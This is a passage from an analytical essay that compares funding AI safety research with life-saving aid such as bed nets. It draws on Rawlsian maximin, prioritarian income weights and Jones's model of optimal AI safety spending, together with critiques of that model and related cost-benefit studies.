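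He is right about size, but the effect of taxes on production is a better reason to treat basic institutions differently. Past some point, taking more from the better-off reduces production so much that less is left for the worst-off. This is why the difference principle supports taxes only up to 50% in the example above. A foundation has no such limit, because moving its last $10 million from nets to the newborn does not make the newborn's treatment less effective. A government's health budget mostly has no such limit either, once the government has fixed the total.

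Rawls's other defence is that extreme conflicts between groups don't arise in real societies, which assumes that the interests of rich and poor are "close-knit". Arrow thought this was plainly false, since a government can cut taxes for the rich and welfare payments for the poor at the same time. He added that if everyone's satisfactions did rise together, maximin and maximising the utilitarian sum would lead to the same policies. The defence therefore assumes away the conflicts in which maximin differs from utilitarianism, along with the bad cases.

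Rawls gives governments another way to justify spending on AI safety. He thought a just society should judge some policies from the position of equal citizens, without considering who gains more. His examples include national defence in a just war and efficient measures for public health and safety. Preventing an AI catastrophe seems to belong with these, although he never discussed it. This argument gives a government a reason to choose the most efficient safety measures, but it doesn't settle how much to take from the poor to pay for them.

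### How much priority should the worse-off have?

Prioritarianism avoids the newborn's absolute claim. It holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but it lets a large enough benefit to someone better off outweigh a small one to the worst-off. A common way to put numbers on this is to weight each extra dollar by

income^(−*η*)

where *η* (the Greek letter eta) sets how strong the priority is. Someone on $70,000 a year has 100 times the income of someone on $700, so the poorer person's dollar counts 100^*η* times as much:

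| Rule | A dollar at $700 compared with one at $70,000 | Compared with one at $710 |
|---|---|---|
| *η* = 0 (no priority) | the same | the same |
| *η* = 1 | 100 times | 1.01 times |
| *η* = 2 | 10,000 times | 1.03 times |
| Maximin | absolute priority | absolute priority |

At *η* = 1, taking $100 from the richer person is worthwhile if more than $1 reaches the poorer one. At *η* = 2, a little over one cent is enough. Even then, a prioritarian hardly cares whether the money goes to the person on $700 or the one on $710, while maximin gives no weight to the one on $710.

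A utilitarian can use the same weights without giving anyone moral priority, because a dollar adds more to a poor person's well-being than to a rich person's. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, it adds 100 times as much for the person on $700. Prioritarians add a further weight because that person's life is going worse. A funder who picks *η* = 2 should therefore know how much of it reflects diminishing returns to income and how much reflects priority, or she may count the same thing twice.

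It is also hard to say why *η* should be 2 instead of 1, though moving from 1 to 2 multiplies the poorer person's weight by another hundred. Rawls's complaint about unexplained weights applies here too. He made the same complaint about mixed theories, such as maximising average well-being while guaranteeing a minimum income, though he accepted that they can be useful in practice. He preferred the difference principle, partly because it is easier to apply, but that matters less if the principle requires giving the newborn everything.

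AI safety can still deserve funding when benefits to the worst-off get heavy weights, because a catastrophe would kill the poor too. Suppose one person lives on $700 and nine live on $70,000. Without weights, giving each of the ten a benefit worth $1 is worth ten times as much as giving $1 to the poorest person alone. If $1 to one of the richer people counts as 1, the totals are 109 and 100 at *η* = 1, and 10,009 and 10,000 at *η* = 2. With strong priority for the worst-off, almost all the value of a programme that protects everyone comes from what it does for the poorest.

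### Ten people and a possible catastrophe

Suppose a government looks after ten people and can choose between two policies. Under the safety policy, one person dies at 5 for lack of health care and nine live to 70, a total of 5 + 9 × 70 = 635 years. Under the welfare policy, all ten live to 70, a total of 700 years, but there is a probability *p* that a catastrophe kills them all at 30, which would reduce the total to 300. The expected total under the welfare policy is

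700(1 − *p*) + 300*p* = 700 − 400*p*.

The safety policy gives more expected years once 700 − 400*p* is less than 635, which happens when *p* is above 65/400, or 16.25%.

The safety policy is never the better choice under maximin. The worst-off person, a child, dies at 5 under that policy but lives to 30 under the welfare policy even if the catastrophe happens. Even at *p* = 100%, following maximin means the other nine people lose a total of 360 years of life so that the child can gain 25.

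A prioritarian can weight each extra year of life as she would weight income, by (years lived)^(−*η*), and average the results over the possible outcomes. At *η* = 1, the value of saving the child is ln(70) − ln(5) = 2.64, and the loss from the catastrophe is 10 × (ln(70) − ln(30)) = 8.47. She chooses safety when *p* is above 2.64/8.47, or about 31%. At *η* = 2, the threshold rises to 97.5%.

But a real catastrophe would kill infants too. Suppose that one of the ten is a year old when it strikes and the other nine are 30. The table gives the risk above which each rule prefers the safety policy:

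| Rule | All ten die at 30 | One dies at 1, nine at 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Total expected years | 16.25% | 15.2% |
| Prioritarian, *η* = 1 | 31.1% | 22.2% |
| Prioritarian, *η* = 2 | 97.5% | 16.0% |
| Maximin, applied to the worst case | never | any risk above zero |

Including the infant barely changes the result for total years, but it reverses the result for maximin, because the worst-off person under the welfare policy may now die at age 1. Under maximin, safety is then the better choice even if *p* is one in a trillion. The strongly prioritarian funder also changes her mind for a wide range of risks, but her choice still depends on the probability.

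Maximin gives another answer if it compares people's prospects instead of the worst case, and Rawls states his principle in terms of expectations. If everyone knows which child will die at 5, that child's expectation under the safety policy is 5 years. The infant's expectation under the welfare policy is 70 − 69*p*, so the catastrophe must be more than 94% likely for the safety policy to be better for whoever has the worst prospects. If nobody knows which of the ten will die young, each expects 63.5 years under the safety policy. The threshold then returns to 16.25% in the original version, where the catastrophe kills everyone at 30.

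The uncertainty about who will die is realistic for bed nets, which protect many children to save a few. But a funder knows that a child in the DRC is at much greater risk than one in California, so she can tell which group has worse prospects. The example also assumes, less realistically, that the safety policy eliminates the risk of catastrophe. If both policies leave some chance of it, the worst case under each includes the same catastrophe, and worst-case maximin again favours whichever policy prevents the other deaths.

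### Which people are the worst-off?

Rawls suggested two rough definitions of the least advantaged: everyone with about an unskilled worker's income and wealth or less, or everyone with less than half the median income and wealth. Both pick out a group within one society. An American government that followed him would help poor Americans, even though most of them are far richer than the people who receive GiveWell's bed nets.

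For a funder who gives priority to the global poor, the choice between bed nets and AI safety depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is. Suppose that a tenth of the living people saved by AI safety are among the world's poorest tenth. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, a dollar spent on safety then saves about a thirtieth as many of the poorest as a dollar spent on nets. If the risk of catastrophe is 5% instead of 0.1%, it saves 1.6 times as many. At that risk, a funder could ignore everyone outside the poorest tenth and still prefer AI safety, provided she trusts Greaves and MacAskill's guess about what safety spending achieves.

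The future victims of a catastrophe may be among the worst-off. A healthy baby in Zurich is well off today, but if she dies in an AI catastrophe at the age of one, she will have had a shorter life than most people who die of malaria. Prioritarians usually consider how a person's whole life goes, so on their view her death matters about as much as anyone else's at that age. A funder who looks only at present income would not count her among the worst-off.

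People who do not yet exist could be worse off than anyone now alive, for instance under a permanent AI-backed tyranny. Under maximin, preventing that tyranny would then take priority, but making a good future longer or more populous would not count as an improvement. Maximin might even favour extinction, since people who never exist cannot be the worst-off members of any generation. Most people who want to put the worst-off first have living people in mind and would reject this conclusion.

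### What the worst-off today owe to later generations

If the present generation is the worst-off, the difference principle seems, oddly, to require no net saving, as Harsanyi pointed out. Technology tends to make later generations richer, and they cannot send anything back, so any saving takes from a poorer generation to help richer ones.

Rawls agreed that this was unacceptable and added a "just savings principle". The people in his thought experiment do not know which generation they belong to, and they care about their descendants. They choose a saving rule they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Under that rule, poor societies save little and richer ones save more, until just institutions are secure. After that, required net saving falls to zero, though each generation must still maintain those institutions and the resources that support them.

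Rawls puts saving before the claims of today's worst-off. If a country has $100 billion to spend and must save 10%, the difference principle applies to the remaining $90 billion. Rawls counted knowledge, skills and culture as capital, along with factories and machines, so research can be a form of saving.

He didn't discuss extinction or AI. But a catastrophe that destroyed just institutions would defeat the purpose of the savings principle, so spending to prevent one fits well under the duty to maintain those institutions. A society would have this duty even if it no longer had to accumulate anything. The savings rates also imply that richer countries should bear most of the cost, which fits AI safety, since the DRC has little to spare.

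This is a much weaker argument for safety than Bostrom's. Rawls thought that saving should secure just institutions, not make later generations as rich or numerous as possible. He also thought that "no generation has stronger claims than any other", so the number of stars people might settle makes no difference. But the principle does not determine how large the safety budget should be, because Rawls thought it impossible to set precise limits on the saving rate.

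Harsanyi objected that Rawls had abandoned the difference principle as soon as it led to a bad result. Rawls treats the people in his thought experiment as self-interested everywhere else, and makes them care about their descendants only to fix this problem. The objection seems fair, though utilitarians have the opposite difficulty. In 1928, Frank Ramsey showed that maximising well-being over time can require a society to save more than half its income.

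Harsanyi's solution was to lower the estimated benefit of saving. He pointed out that some countries had dug expensive canals just before railways made the canals nearly useless. Safety methods designed for today's AI models could also become nearly useless.

### How far the duty to other countries goes

Rawls did not extend the difference principle to the whole world. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he proposed a duty of assistance to "burdened societies", which lack the resources, skills or political traditions to run a just or decent government. Once a society can manage its own affairs in a reasonably just or decent way, richer countries owe it no further assistance, even if it is still much poorer than they are.

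He illustrated the cut-off with two countries that start out equally rich. One industrialises and saves, while the other prefers a slower, more rural life. Some decades later, the first is twice as wealthy. If both are decently governed and made their choices freely, he saw no reason to tax the first to benefit the second.

Because the duty has a cut-off, it can be fully met. A rich country could in principle do its share and have money left for AI safety, however much poverty remained. A $100 million foundation could not reach the target alone, but Rawls gave the duty to peoples, acting through their governments, so his view doesn't require a foundation to spend everything trying.

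Cosmopolitan philosophers, who take individuals everywhere as the basic concern of justice, think Rawls was wrong to limit the difference principle to a single society. Charles Beitz argued in 1979 that trade and investment already bind countries into one system of cooperation, so the principle should apply worldwide. Thomas Pogge made a similar case in *Realizing Rawls* (1989). If it is unfair for a child's prospects to depend on her parents' class, it seems at least as unfair for them to depend on the country she was born in.

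Rawls could reply that the two countries in his example made their own choices, but the children born there had no part in them. The cosmopolitan view also gives stronger support for funding bed nets. A poor country can have a decent government and widespread malaria, and under Rawls's cut-off the duty to assist it might already have ended. But a global difference principle removes the limit on this duty that left room for AI safety spending. It would require transfers until they no longer helped the world's poorest people, and no government or foundation is near that point.

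### Does priority for the worse-off overturn longtermism?

Greaves and MacAskill think that giving priority to the worse-off does not defeat strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most, even though future people may be much richer than today's poor. They extend their point about risk aversion, with minor changes, to ex post prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to people whose lives actually turn out badly, as in the ten-person table, instead of to people with poor prospects.

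They give this claim a single sentence, but a simple calculation supports it for most finite weights. On their smallest estimate of the future population, AI safety saves 4,000 times as many lives as nets for the same money. Suppose that the moral value of a life is the square root of its length in years. If a child who would have died at 5 lives to 70 instead, the gain is √70 − √5 ≈ 6.1, while a new life of 70 years is worth √70 ≈ 8.4. Giving priority to the worse-off therefore makes the saved child's extra years count for less than a whole new life, so it doesn't reduce AI safety's lead.

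This comparison depends on treating a new life as a benefit. The analogy with risk aversion is weak here, because extinction doesn't make the people who would have lived later badly off. A prioritarian who places no value on creating new people can reject most of the 4,000-fold lead without discounting anyone's well-being.

The analogy works better for a lasting AI tyranny, because a prioritarian has a stronger reason than a utilitarian to help the people who would suffer under it.

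Income weights could also favour nets if AI safety mainly made future people richer. Suppose those people would have $70,000 a year anyway and the children's families have $700. At *η* = 2, a dollar to the families would then count 10,000 times as much. That would more than cancel a 4,000-fold advantage for AI safety in dollars of benefit, but not the 40-million-fold advantage in Greaves and MacAskill's middle estimate.

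## How much would a society spend on AI safety for its own members' sake?

People have a selfish reason to pay for AI safety, because an AI catastrophe could kill them. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, concludes that even a society that cares nothing for future generations can justify spending at least 1% of gross domestic product (GDP) a year in most of the cases he considers. For the United States, that is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026). Philanthropists worldwide expect to commit less than a hundredth of that to AI safety in 2026.

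The result depends on how much each dollar spent reduces the risk, which nobody knows. The larger figures also seem to leave out most of the cost.

### One person who stands for everybody

Jones models a society as one average person. She splits her income, *y*, between safety, *x*, and consumption, *c*. After a period of about ten years, AI kills everyone with probability δ(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. If she survives, the rest of her life is worth *V*. She chooses *x* to maximise

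*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) · β · *V*, where *c* + *x* = *y*.

Here *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction she gets from consumption, and β makes later years count slightly less than present ones.

One more dollar for safety costs her *u*′(*c*), the satisfaction she would have got from consuming it. In return, her risk falls by −δ′(*x*), and she multiplies that by the value of the life she might lose. At the best level of spending, the cost and the gain are equal:

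*u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) · β · *V*

This is the rule from the two-goal model, with her own consumption in the place of welfare benefits. Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing by *u*′(*c*) · *c* gives

*x*/*c* = (−δ′(*x*) · *x*/δ(*x*)) × δ(*x*) × (β*V*/(*u*′(*c*) · *c*)).

If *s* is the share of her income that goes to safety, then *x*/*c* = *s*/(1 − *s*), so

*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

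Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of average consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life is worth around 180 years of consumption.

For the other two terms, Jones picks numbers he considers low. He supposes that 1% more spending would lower the risk by 0.01% of itself, for example from 1% to 0.9999%, and that the risk is 1% over the next two decades. Then

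0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%,

so it could be right to spend at least 1.8% of GDP. He calls this a lower bound, but nobody has measured the 0.01. If it were 0.001, the result would be 0.18%.

### What the spending buys

To find the best amount, Jones needs the risk at every level of spending. He assumes that some of the risk will remain whatever anyone does, while the rest shrinks exponentially:

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ) · δ₀ + φ · δ₀ · e^(−α*Nx*)

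The starting risk is δ₀, φ is the fraction of it that money can remove, and *N* is the number of people who each spend *x*. The remaining parameter, α, is hard to picture, so he sets it by asking what fraction ξ of the removable risk would disappear if society spent a whole year's GDP on safety. If *z* is total spending in years of GDP, the formula becomes

δ = (1 − φ) · δ₀ + φ · δ₀ · (1 − ξ)^*z*.

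In his baseline, the starting risk is 1%, and spending can lower it to no less than 0.5%. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, cutting the total to 0.75%. A second year's GDP would cut it to 0.625%.

He also lowers the value of life from 180 to about 120 years of consumption. He discounts the future by 1% a year, and the risk arrives in ten years, when a 40-year-old who now has 40 years left will have only 30.

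The average person wouldn't spend everything on safety, because the more she spends, the more she needs each dollar she has left. Jones models utility from consumption *c* as *u*(*c*) = *ū* − 1/*c*, where *ū* is a constant that sets how good it is to be alive, so someone whose consumption falls by half values her last dollar four times as much.

### The results

In the baseline, Jones finds that the average person should spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. He then changes one assumption at a time:

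| Assumption changed | Best share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of it | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
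| The risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Spending falls if safety work is less effective than in the baseline, because each dollar then reduces risk by less. It also falls if the work is more effective, because a smaller budget is then enough to remove most of the risk that safety work can remove.

The last row adds one future generation as large as the present one. Jones counts a newborn's life as worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, so this generation adds twice the original value of life to what is at stake. The best share of GDP to spend on AI safety nearly doubles. Even this counts only a tiny fraction of the 10^14 or more future people in Greaves and MacAskill's estimates.

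Jones doesn't claim to know the right inputs, so he also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random. The starting risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of it that spending could remove from 0% to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%, with few runs in between.

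With one future generation included, the average rises to 18.4%, and spending nothing is best in only 15.0% of runs. With no concern for later generations but a starting risk that can be as high as 10%, the average is 20.7%. These averages depend on the ranges Jones chose. For instance, he treats a risk of 0.1% as just as likely as a risk of 1.9%, which reflects ignorance about the risk rather than a finding about AI.

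The figures come from Jones's March 2025 draft, and slides Jones presented that August repeat the simulation results. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, who edited the published volume, also gives a baseline of around 16%.

### When the best amount is zero

The average person should spend nothing if even the first dollar isn't worth it. When *x* = 0, the risk falls by α*N* · φ · δ₀ for each extra unit of spending, so she keeps her money if

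*u*′(*y*) > α*N* · φ · δ₀ · β · *V*.

Jones then divides both sides by *u*′(*y*) and uses the approximation α*N* ≈ ξ*T*, where *T* is the number of years before the risk arrives. The condition becomes

ξ · *T* · *W* < 1.

*W* is the most she would pay, in years of income, to get rid of all the removable risk. In the baseline, *W* is 0.5 × 1% × 120 = 0.6 years, or about seven months' income. Then ξ · *T* · *W* = 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so she spends on safety.

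If safety work were five times less effective, the result would be 0.6 and she would spend nothing. The same would happen if the removable share were five times smaller or the starting risk were 0.1%. Zero spending is possible here because the first dollar has only a limited value, unlike in the logarithmic two-goal model.

### Ten years of spending and one year of cost

The baseline result looks wrong when converted to dollars. GDP per person in the United States is about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person. That spending lowers the average person's risk by a third of a percentage point. If a life is valued at $10 million, this reduction is worth about $33,000 to her, a quarter of what she pays.

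The problem seems to be a mismatch in units. Jones counts all ten years of spending when calculating how much it reduces risk, which is why *T* appears in the condition for zero spending. But he measures the value of life in years of consumption and compares it with the cost of only one year's spending. If the cost also covers ten years, *T* cancels out and the condition becomes roughly ξ · *W* < 1. In the baseline, ξ · *W* is 0.3, so the optimal spending is zero.

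Large budgets can still be justified after this correction. With a ten-year period, it means that the risk must be about ten times as high to justify any given share of GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year would then be right if the starting risk were 10%, and 8.3% if it were 5%. These risks are the two median answers in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites. Below a risk of about 2.4%, with the other baseline values unchanged, the average person should spend nothing. Most runs in the main simulation, where the risk never exceeds 2%, would probably also result in zero spending.

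The simple 1.8% estimate has the same problem. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari expresses it in dollars as 0.01 × $100,000, or $1,000 per person, which is the total to spend before the risk arrives. For 340 million Americans, that is $340 billion, or $17 billion a year over two decades. This is still more than nine times what philanthropists expect to commit to AI safety in 2026, so Jones may well be right that society spends too little, but the shortfall would be much smaller than his headline figures suggest.

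With the cost corrected, a lot depends on the survey. Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, lists several reasons to distrust it, including that people tend to overstate small probabilities. He also quotes Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, who complained that many of the questions are written from the perspective of people already worried about extinction.

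### How much risk does a dollar remove?

Jones's baseline value for the effectiveness of safety spending is an assumption, and Greaves and MacAskill assumed a value about 900 times higher. They supposed that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of AI catastrophes. In Jones's baseline, the first $1 billion, about 1/31,000 of American GDP, removes about 0.001% of the risk.

If the starting risk is 1%, Greaves and MacAskill's figure implies that spending $1 billion would avert about 34,000 expected American deaths, at a cost of roughly $29,000 each. Jones's figure implies that it would avert 38, at about $26 million each. If the government values a life at $10 million, it should spend the money if Greaves and MacAskill's figure is right, but not if Jones's is.

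No experiment could directly measure how much safety spending lowers the chance of extinction, because researchers can't compare the same century under different safety budgets. They can measure narrower things, such as whether a training method makes a model less deceptive, but they would still have to estimate how much that reduces the risk. A reader of the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, so a factor of more than 1,000) asked in the comments how much risk reduction the author had assumed per dollar. The reader added that many people who work on AI risk accuse each other of making it worse. Jones's formula excludes the possibility that safety spending raises the risk, since δ(*x*) can only fall as *x* rises.

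It is also unclear what the money would pay for. The economist Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI progress dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. Lashkari makes the milder point that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how fast companies develop AI. The main cost would then be lost income, but Jones holds income, *y*, fixed whatever the society does about safety. He mentions slowing down and concentrating on narrow AI, for uses such as medical research, as possible strategies, but his model doesn't include the growth that either would sacrifice.

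Lashkari also considers a society that can't put a single probability on the risk. It could judge each policy by the most pessimistic probabilities that are still plausible, but this caution doesn't by itself favour a large safety budget. If the society is unsure only about how large the risk is, it spends more, because it plans for the high end of the range. If it also doubts that safety work helps, the most pessimistic view is that the money achieves nothing, so it should keep the money.

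### What governments have paid to avoid extinction

Jones takes some comfort from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount. Chevalier thinks the comparison with AI risk is weak because people who stayed home mostly protected themselves, and a government that pays for vaccines can give them to its own citizens first. If one country prevents extinction, everyone benefits, whether or not they helped to pay.

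She suggests asteroid defence as a closer comparison. She estimates that an asteroid has about a 2.4-in-a-million chance each year of destroying the United States or a large part of it, and guesses that NASA's programme has halved this risk. Over ten years, that averts about 4,100 expected American deaths, for a total cost she generously puts at $3 billion. The United States has therefore paid about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes as Jones's benchmark. If Jones used $0.75 million in his baseline, the best AI safety budget would be zero, even without correcting the cost.

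It's hard to say whether this means Jones's valuation is too high or spending on asteroid defence is too low. Chevalier considers that people may really think extinction is less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. Or they may want protection but be bad at judging tiny probabilities. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence, so the public doesn't seem opposed to paying for it. Voters have even less to go on with AI, because experts disagree about the probability.

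Many countries spend almost nothing on asteroid defense and rely on the United States and Europe. Chevalier expects the same free riding on AI safety research, and thinks other countries might even take more risks to gain an advantage if the United States restricted its AI companies. Jones told Gilson that AI companies face a similar problem, because each can reason that slowing down alone would not change what the others do.

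The average person in Jones's model doesn't face this problem, because she decides for everyone. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so if their government acts alone and counts only American lives, it pays the whole cost but ignores about 96% of the lives its spending protects.

### How much danger is abundance worth?

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) assume that AI can do every economically valuable task better than people. In their best scenario, AI shares human goals and the economy grows as fast as the supply of computing hardware, which has historically grown 20% to 30% a year. In the bad scenarios, AI takes over and humanity dies out, either immediately or later. They ask how much risk a benevolent planner would accept for this growth, and how much the planner would pay to avoid the risk.

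In Growiec and Prettner's model, a social planner would tolerate an immediate risk of extinction from AI only if it were below 0.28%. Even at the AI researcher Yann LeCun's very low estimates of the risk, the planner would pay at least 10% of consumption a year for AI safety. If the risk can't be reduced to zero, the planner may prefer not to develop the AI at all.

These results depend on the assumption that people can get only so much satisfaction from consumption. Someone who already has a good life would then gain little from becoming a thousand times richer, so a small chance of death is enough to make her refuse the gamble. Growiec and Prettner say that only unlimited satisfaction can overturn their baseline result, because enough wealth could then make up for almost any danger. Even then, they find that the planner would pay a remarkable amount to lower the risk.

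Both studies support much more spending on safety, but each relies on a formula for how people value money compared with survival, so they are not independent measurements of how much safety is worth. The 10% figure is also a willingness to pay, like *W* in Jones's model. A person may be willing to pay $50,000 for a cure that doesn't exist, but it would still be a mistake to spend that much on a drug that probably doesn't work.

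### What voters will accept

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments should use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for catastrophes, just as they do for roads or pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. From the philosopher Toby Ord, they take risks over the next century of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. The chance of at least one is then

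1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 17%,

or about 1.85% per decade if the risk stays constant. A catastrophe that kills 5 billion out of 9 billion people kills five-ninths of them, which gives each American about a 1% chance of dying this way in the next decade. Shulman and Thornley say this is ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. AI accounts for a little over half of it, or about 0.6%.

They conclude that many of the measures open to governments would benefit people alive today enough to justify the cost. Their examples include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines and safer laboratories. A government can find out what these measures cost and roughly what they do, which makes them easier to assess than a general "AI safety" budget. AI projects might not pass the same test.

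Shulman and Thornley care about the far future, but they think a policy based on the longtermist argument would be too demanding for a democracy. If losing future generations is an overwhelming moral loss, a government should impose extreme sacrifices on people alive today for even a tiny reduction in the risk of losing them. Most voters care only somewhat about whether future generations exist, so they would reject such a policy, though they might well accept one that protects their own lives at a reasonable price.

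Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists would give up little by accepting a policy based on cost-benefit analysis, because it would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist policy. Jones's baseline results offer some support. Selfish spending lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points, and counting a future generation nearly doubles the budget but lowers the risk by only another 0.11 points. But this result follows from his assumptions that returns diminish rapidly and that no amount of spending can reduce the risk below a certain level. If AI safety spending made no serious progress until the budget was very large, voters might stop funding it too soon.

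Shulman and Thornley see some role for longtermism in politics. They think longtermists can try to persuade voters to pay for things that mainly help later generations, such as refuges from which people could rebuild civilisation, and that governments should provide these when voters are willing. This reasoning does not apply to a private foundation, which can spend its money on the far future without voters' approval.

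### What an average person leaves out

A society made up of one average person has no worst-off member. Suppose instead that it has two people, who consume $100,000 and $12,000 a year. Their average consumption is $56,000, as in Jones's calculation. A 1% levy on both raises $1,120, but the government could also raise it all from the richer person.

Average consumption is the same either way, so Jones's model treats the two taxes as equally good. Yet by his formula for satisfaction, a dollar matters about 69 times as much to the poorer person. The $120 she pays under the flat levy therefore hurts her as much as losing $8,300 would hurt the richer person. In total, the flat levy does about eight times as much harm as taxing only the richer person. A society would need to know who would pay before deciding whether safety is worth 1% of GDP. Jones mentions a possible tax on AI chips to fund safety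 research, but he doesn't work out who would bear it.

The benefits are unequal too, at least in dollars, because richer people will pay more for the same cut in their risk of death. Studies cited by Lashkari find that the value of a statistical life rises by 0.5% to 1% when income rises by 1%. Chevalier notes that European estimates are about half as high as American ones. If the value rises in proportion to income, and the life of an American who consumes $56,000 a year is valued at $10 million, then the life of someone in the DRC who lives on $700 is valued at $125,000. Extinction would kill both, but a test that adds up willingness to pay counts the American 80 times as heavily. Income weights of the kind prioritarians use can offset this, though Jones doesn't use them.

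Jones's formula makes the value rise much faster, roughly with the square of consumption, and it doesn't work for poor people. If an average American's remaining 40 years are worth 180 years of consumption, each year of life is worth about 4.5 years of consumption. That makes *ū* about 5.5, so *ū* − 1/*c* falls to zero at 18% of average American consumption, or about $10,000 a year. The formula implies that people who consume less than that would be better off dead, but billions of people do, and they plainly disagree. This isn't a problem for Jones's own use of the formula, which he chose to describe an average American, but it makes the formula unsuitable for estimating how much AI safety is worth to the global poor.

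A poor country that cares only about its own members should also fund other things before AI safety. Even if it values a life at $125,000, bed nets that avert a death for every $4,100 are worth about 30 times what they cost. The government of the DRC would need very strong evidence about AI safety before it moved money there from nets. An American government with the same aim has no such option at home, because it has already funded most of the cheap ways to keep its citizens alive.

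In Jones's model, safety competes only with the average person's own consumption, so if too little is spent on safety, she should drive an older car or live in a smaller house, rather than have her government cut foreign aid. If Americans valued a child's life in the DRC at even $100,000, which is 1% of the value their government uses for an American life, the nets would be worth 24 times their cost. There would then be a strong case for spending some of the money that now goes to consumption on nets as well.

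## How do models compare AI safety with saving lives through aid?

At $5,000 per life saved, $1 billion of aid saves 200,000 people. Spending the same sum on AI safety saves as many living people, in expectation, if it lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.0025 percentage points, or 1 in 40,000. Nobody has measured whether the spending has that effect. Models that compare the two differ mostly in their assumptions about how much risk a dollar removes and in how they count people who don't exist yet.

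### Splitting income three ways

The average person in Jones's model has no way to help strangers. An extension of the model lets her divide her income between her own consumption, aid that saves particular lives abroad, and AI safety. She cares somewhat about strangers, by an amount estimated from what countries already spend on life-saving aid.

A country that gives up some consumption to save strangers must place some value on their lives. An AI catastrophe would kill those strangers too, so to be consistent, the country should count about eight billion lives when it sets its safety budget, not only those of its own citizens. In the extension, counting these lives raises the best level of safety spending from the 1.8% of GDP in Jones's quick estimate to about 4%. The extra money comes out of consumption, so it doesn't require cutting aid such as bed nets for the poor.

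Jones's 1.8% seems to be a total to spend before the risk arrives, and if so, the 4% is too. For the United States, the annual amount would rise from about $17 billion to about $38 billion.

Someone who values a stranger's life as much as her own faces a simpler problem. Her own survival is one life among eight billion, so it hardly affects her choice, and aid and safety become two ways of buying the same thing. Let *A*(*a*) be the lives she expects to save by giving *a* to aid, and *S*(*x*) the lives she expects to save by giving *x* to safety. With a fixed budget, she moves money between them until

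*A*′(*a*) = *S*′(*x*),

so that the last dollar saves as many lives in either. Unlike in the two-goal budget model, she has no weight to choose. If one use saves more lives per dollar however much it receives, it gets everything.

More altruism can therefore make safety harder to justify. Suppose that the American government values each of 340 million American lives at $10 million and each foreign life at some lower amount. It can save foreigners through aid at $5,000 each. The table gives the cut in extinction risk that $1 billion of safety spending must achieve to be worth as much to that government as $1 billion of aid:

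| Value placed on a foreign life | Value of $1 billion in aid | Cut in risk needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $1 billion | 0.00003 |
| $100,000 | $20 billion | 0.0005 |
| $1 million | $200 billion | 0.0018 |
| $10 million | $2 trillion | 0.0025 |

Aid saves only foreigners, while AI safety also protects Americans. A government that cares little about foreigners will therefore prefer safety even if it does little good per dollar. A government that values everyone equally should require safety to do about 85 times as much good per dollar as the first government would require.

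### What do aid budgets reveal?

Raising safety spending from 1.8% to 4% requires a lot of altruism. Jones's figures put the value of American lives at $3,400 trillion (340 million people × $10 million each). For spending to reach 4%, foreign lives have to add about $4,200 trillion, or roughly $540,000 for each of the other 7.7 billion people.

A government that pays $5,000 to save a foreigner's life values that life at $5,000 or more. If it stops while others could still be saved at that price, it apparently doesn't value their lives at much more than that. At $5,000 each, all foreign lives together would be valued at about 1% as much as all American lives, and including them would raise the best AI safety budget from 1.8% of GDP to 1.82%.

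Governments may well pay far more than $5,000 per life saved, because much of their aid goes to less effective programmes. But that doesn't show they would knowingly pay that much to save a life. The extension's author replies that aid budgets massively understate how much people care about others. That may be true, but the case for 4% would then depend on concern that voters haven't acted on, and not only on consistency with what they already do.

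Governments also use aid to win allies, open markets and discourage migration. The extension partly accounts for this by counting only aid meant to save lives, though a health programme can also serve diplomacy.

A harder problem is that aid goes mainly to poor countries. A voter who supports aid because the recipients are poor may feel no duty to pay for the safety of people in Norway or Japan, who can pay for it themselves. If the altruism inferred from aid covers only the poorest 700 million people, the extension's figure falls from 4% to about 2%.

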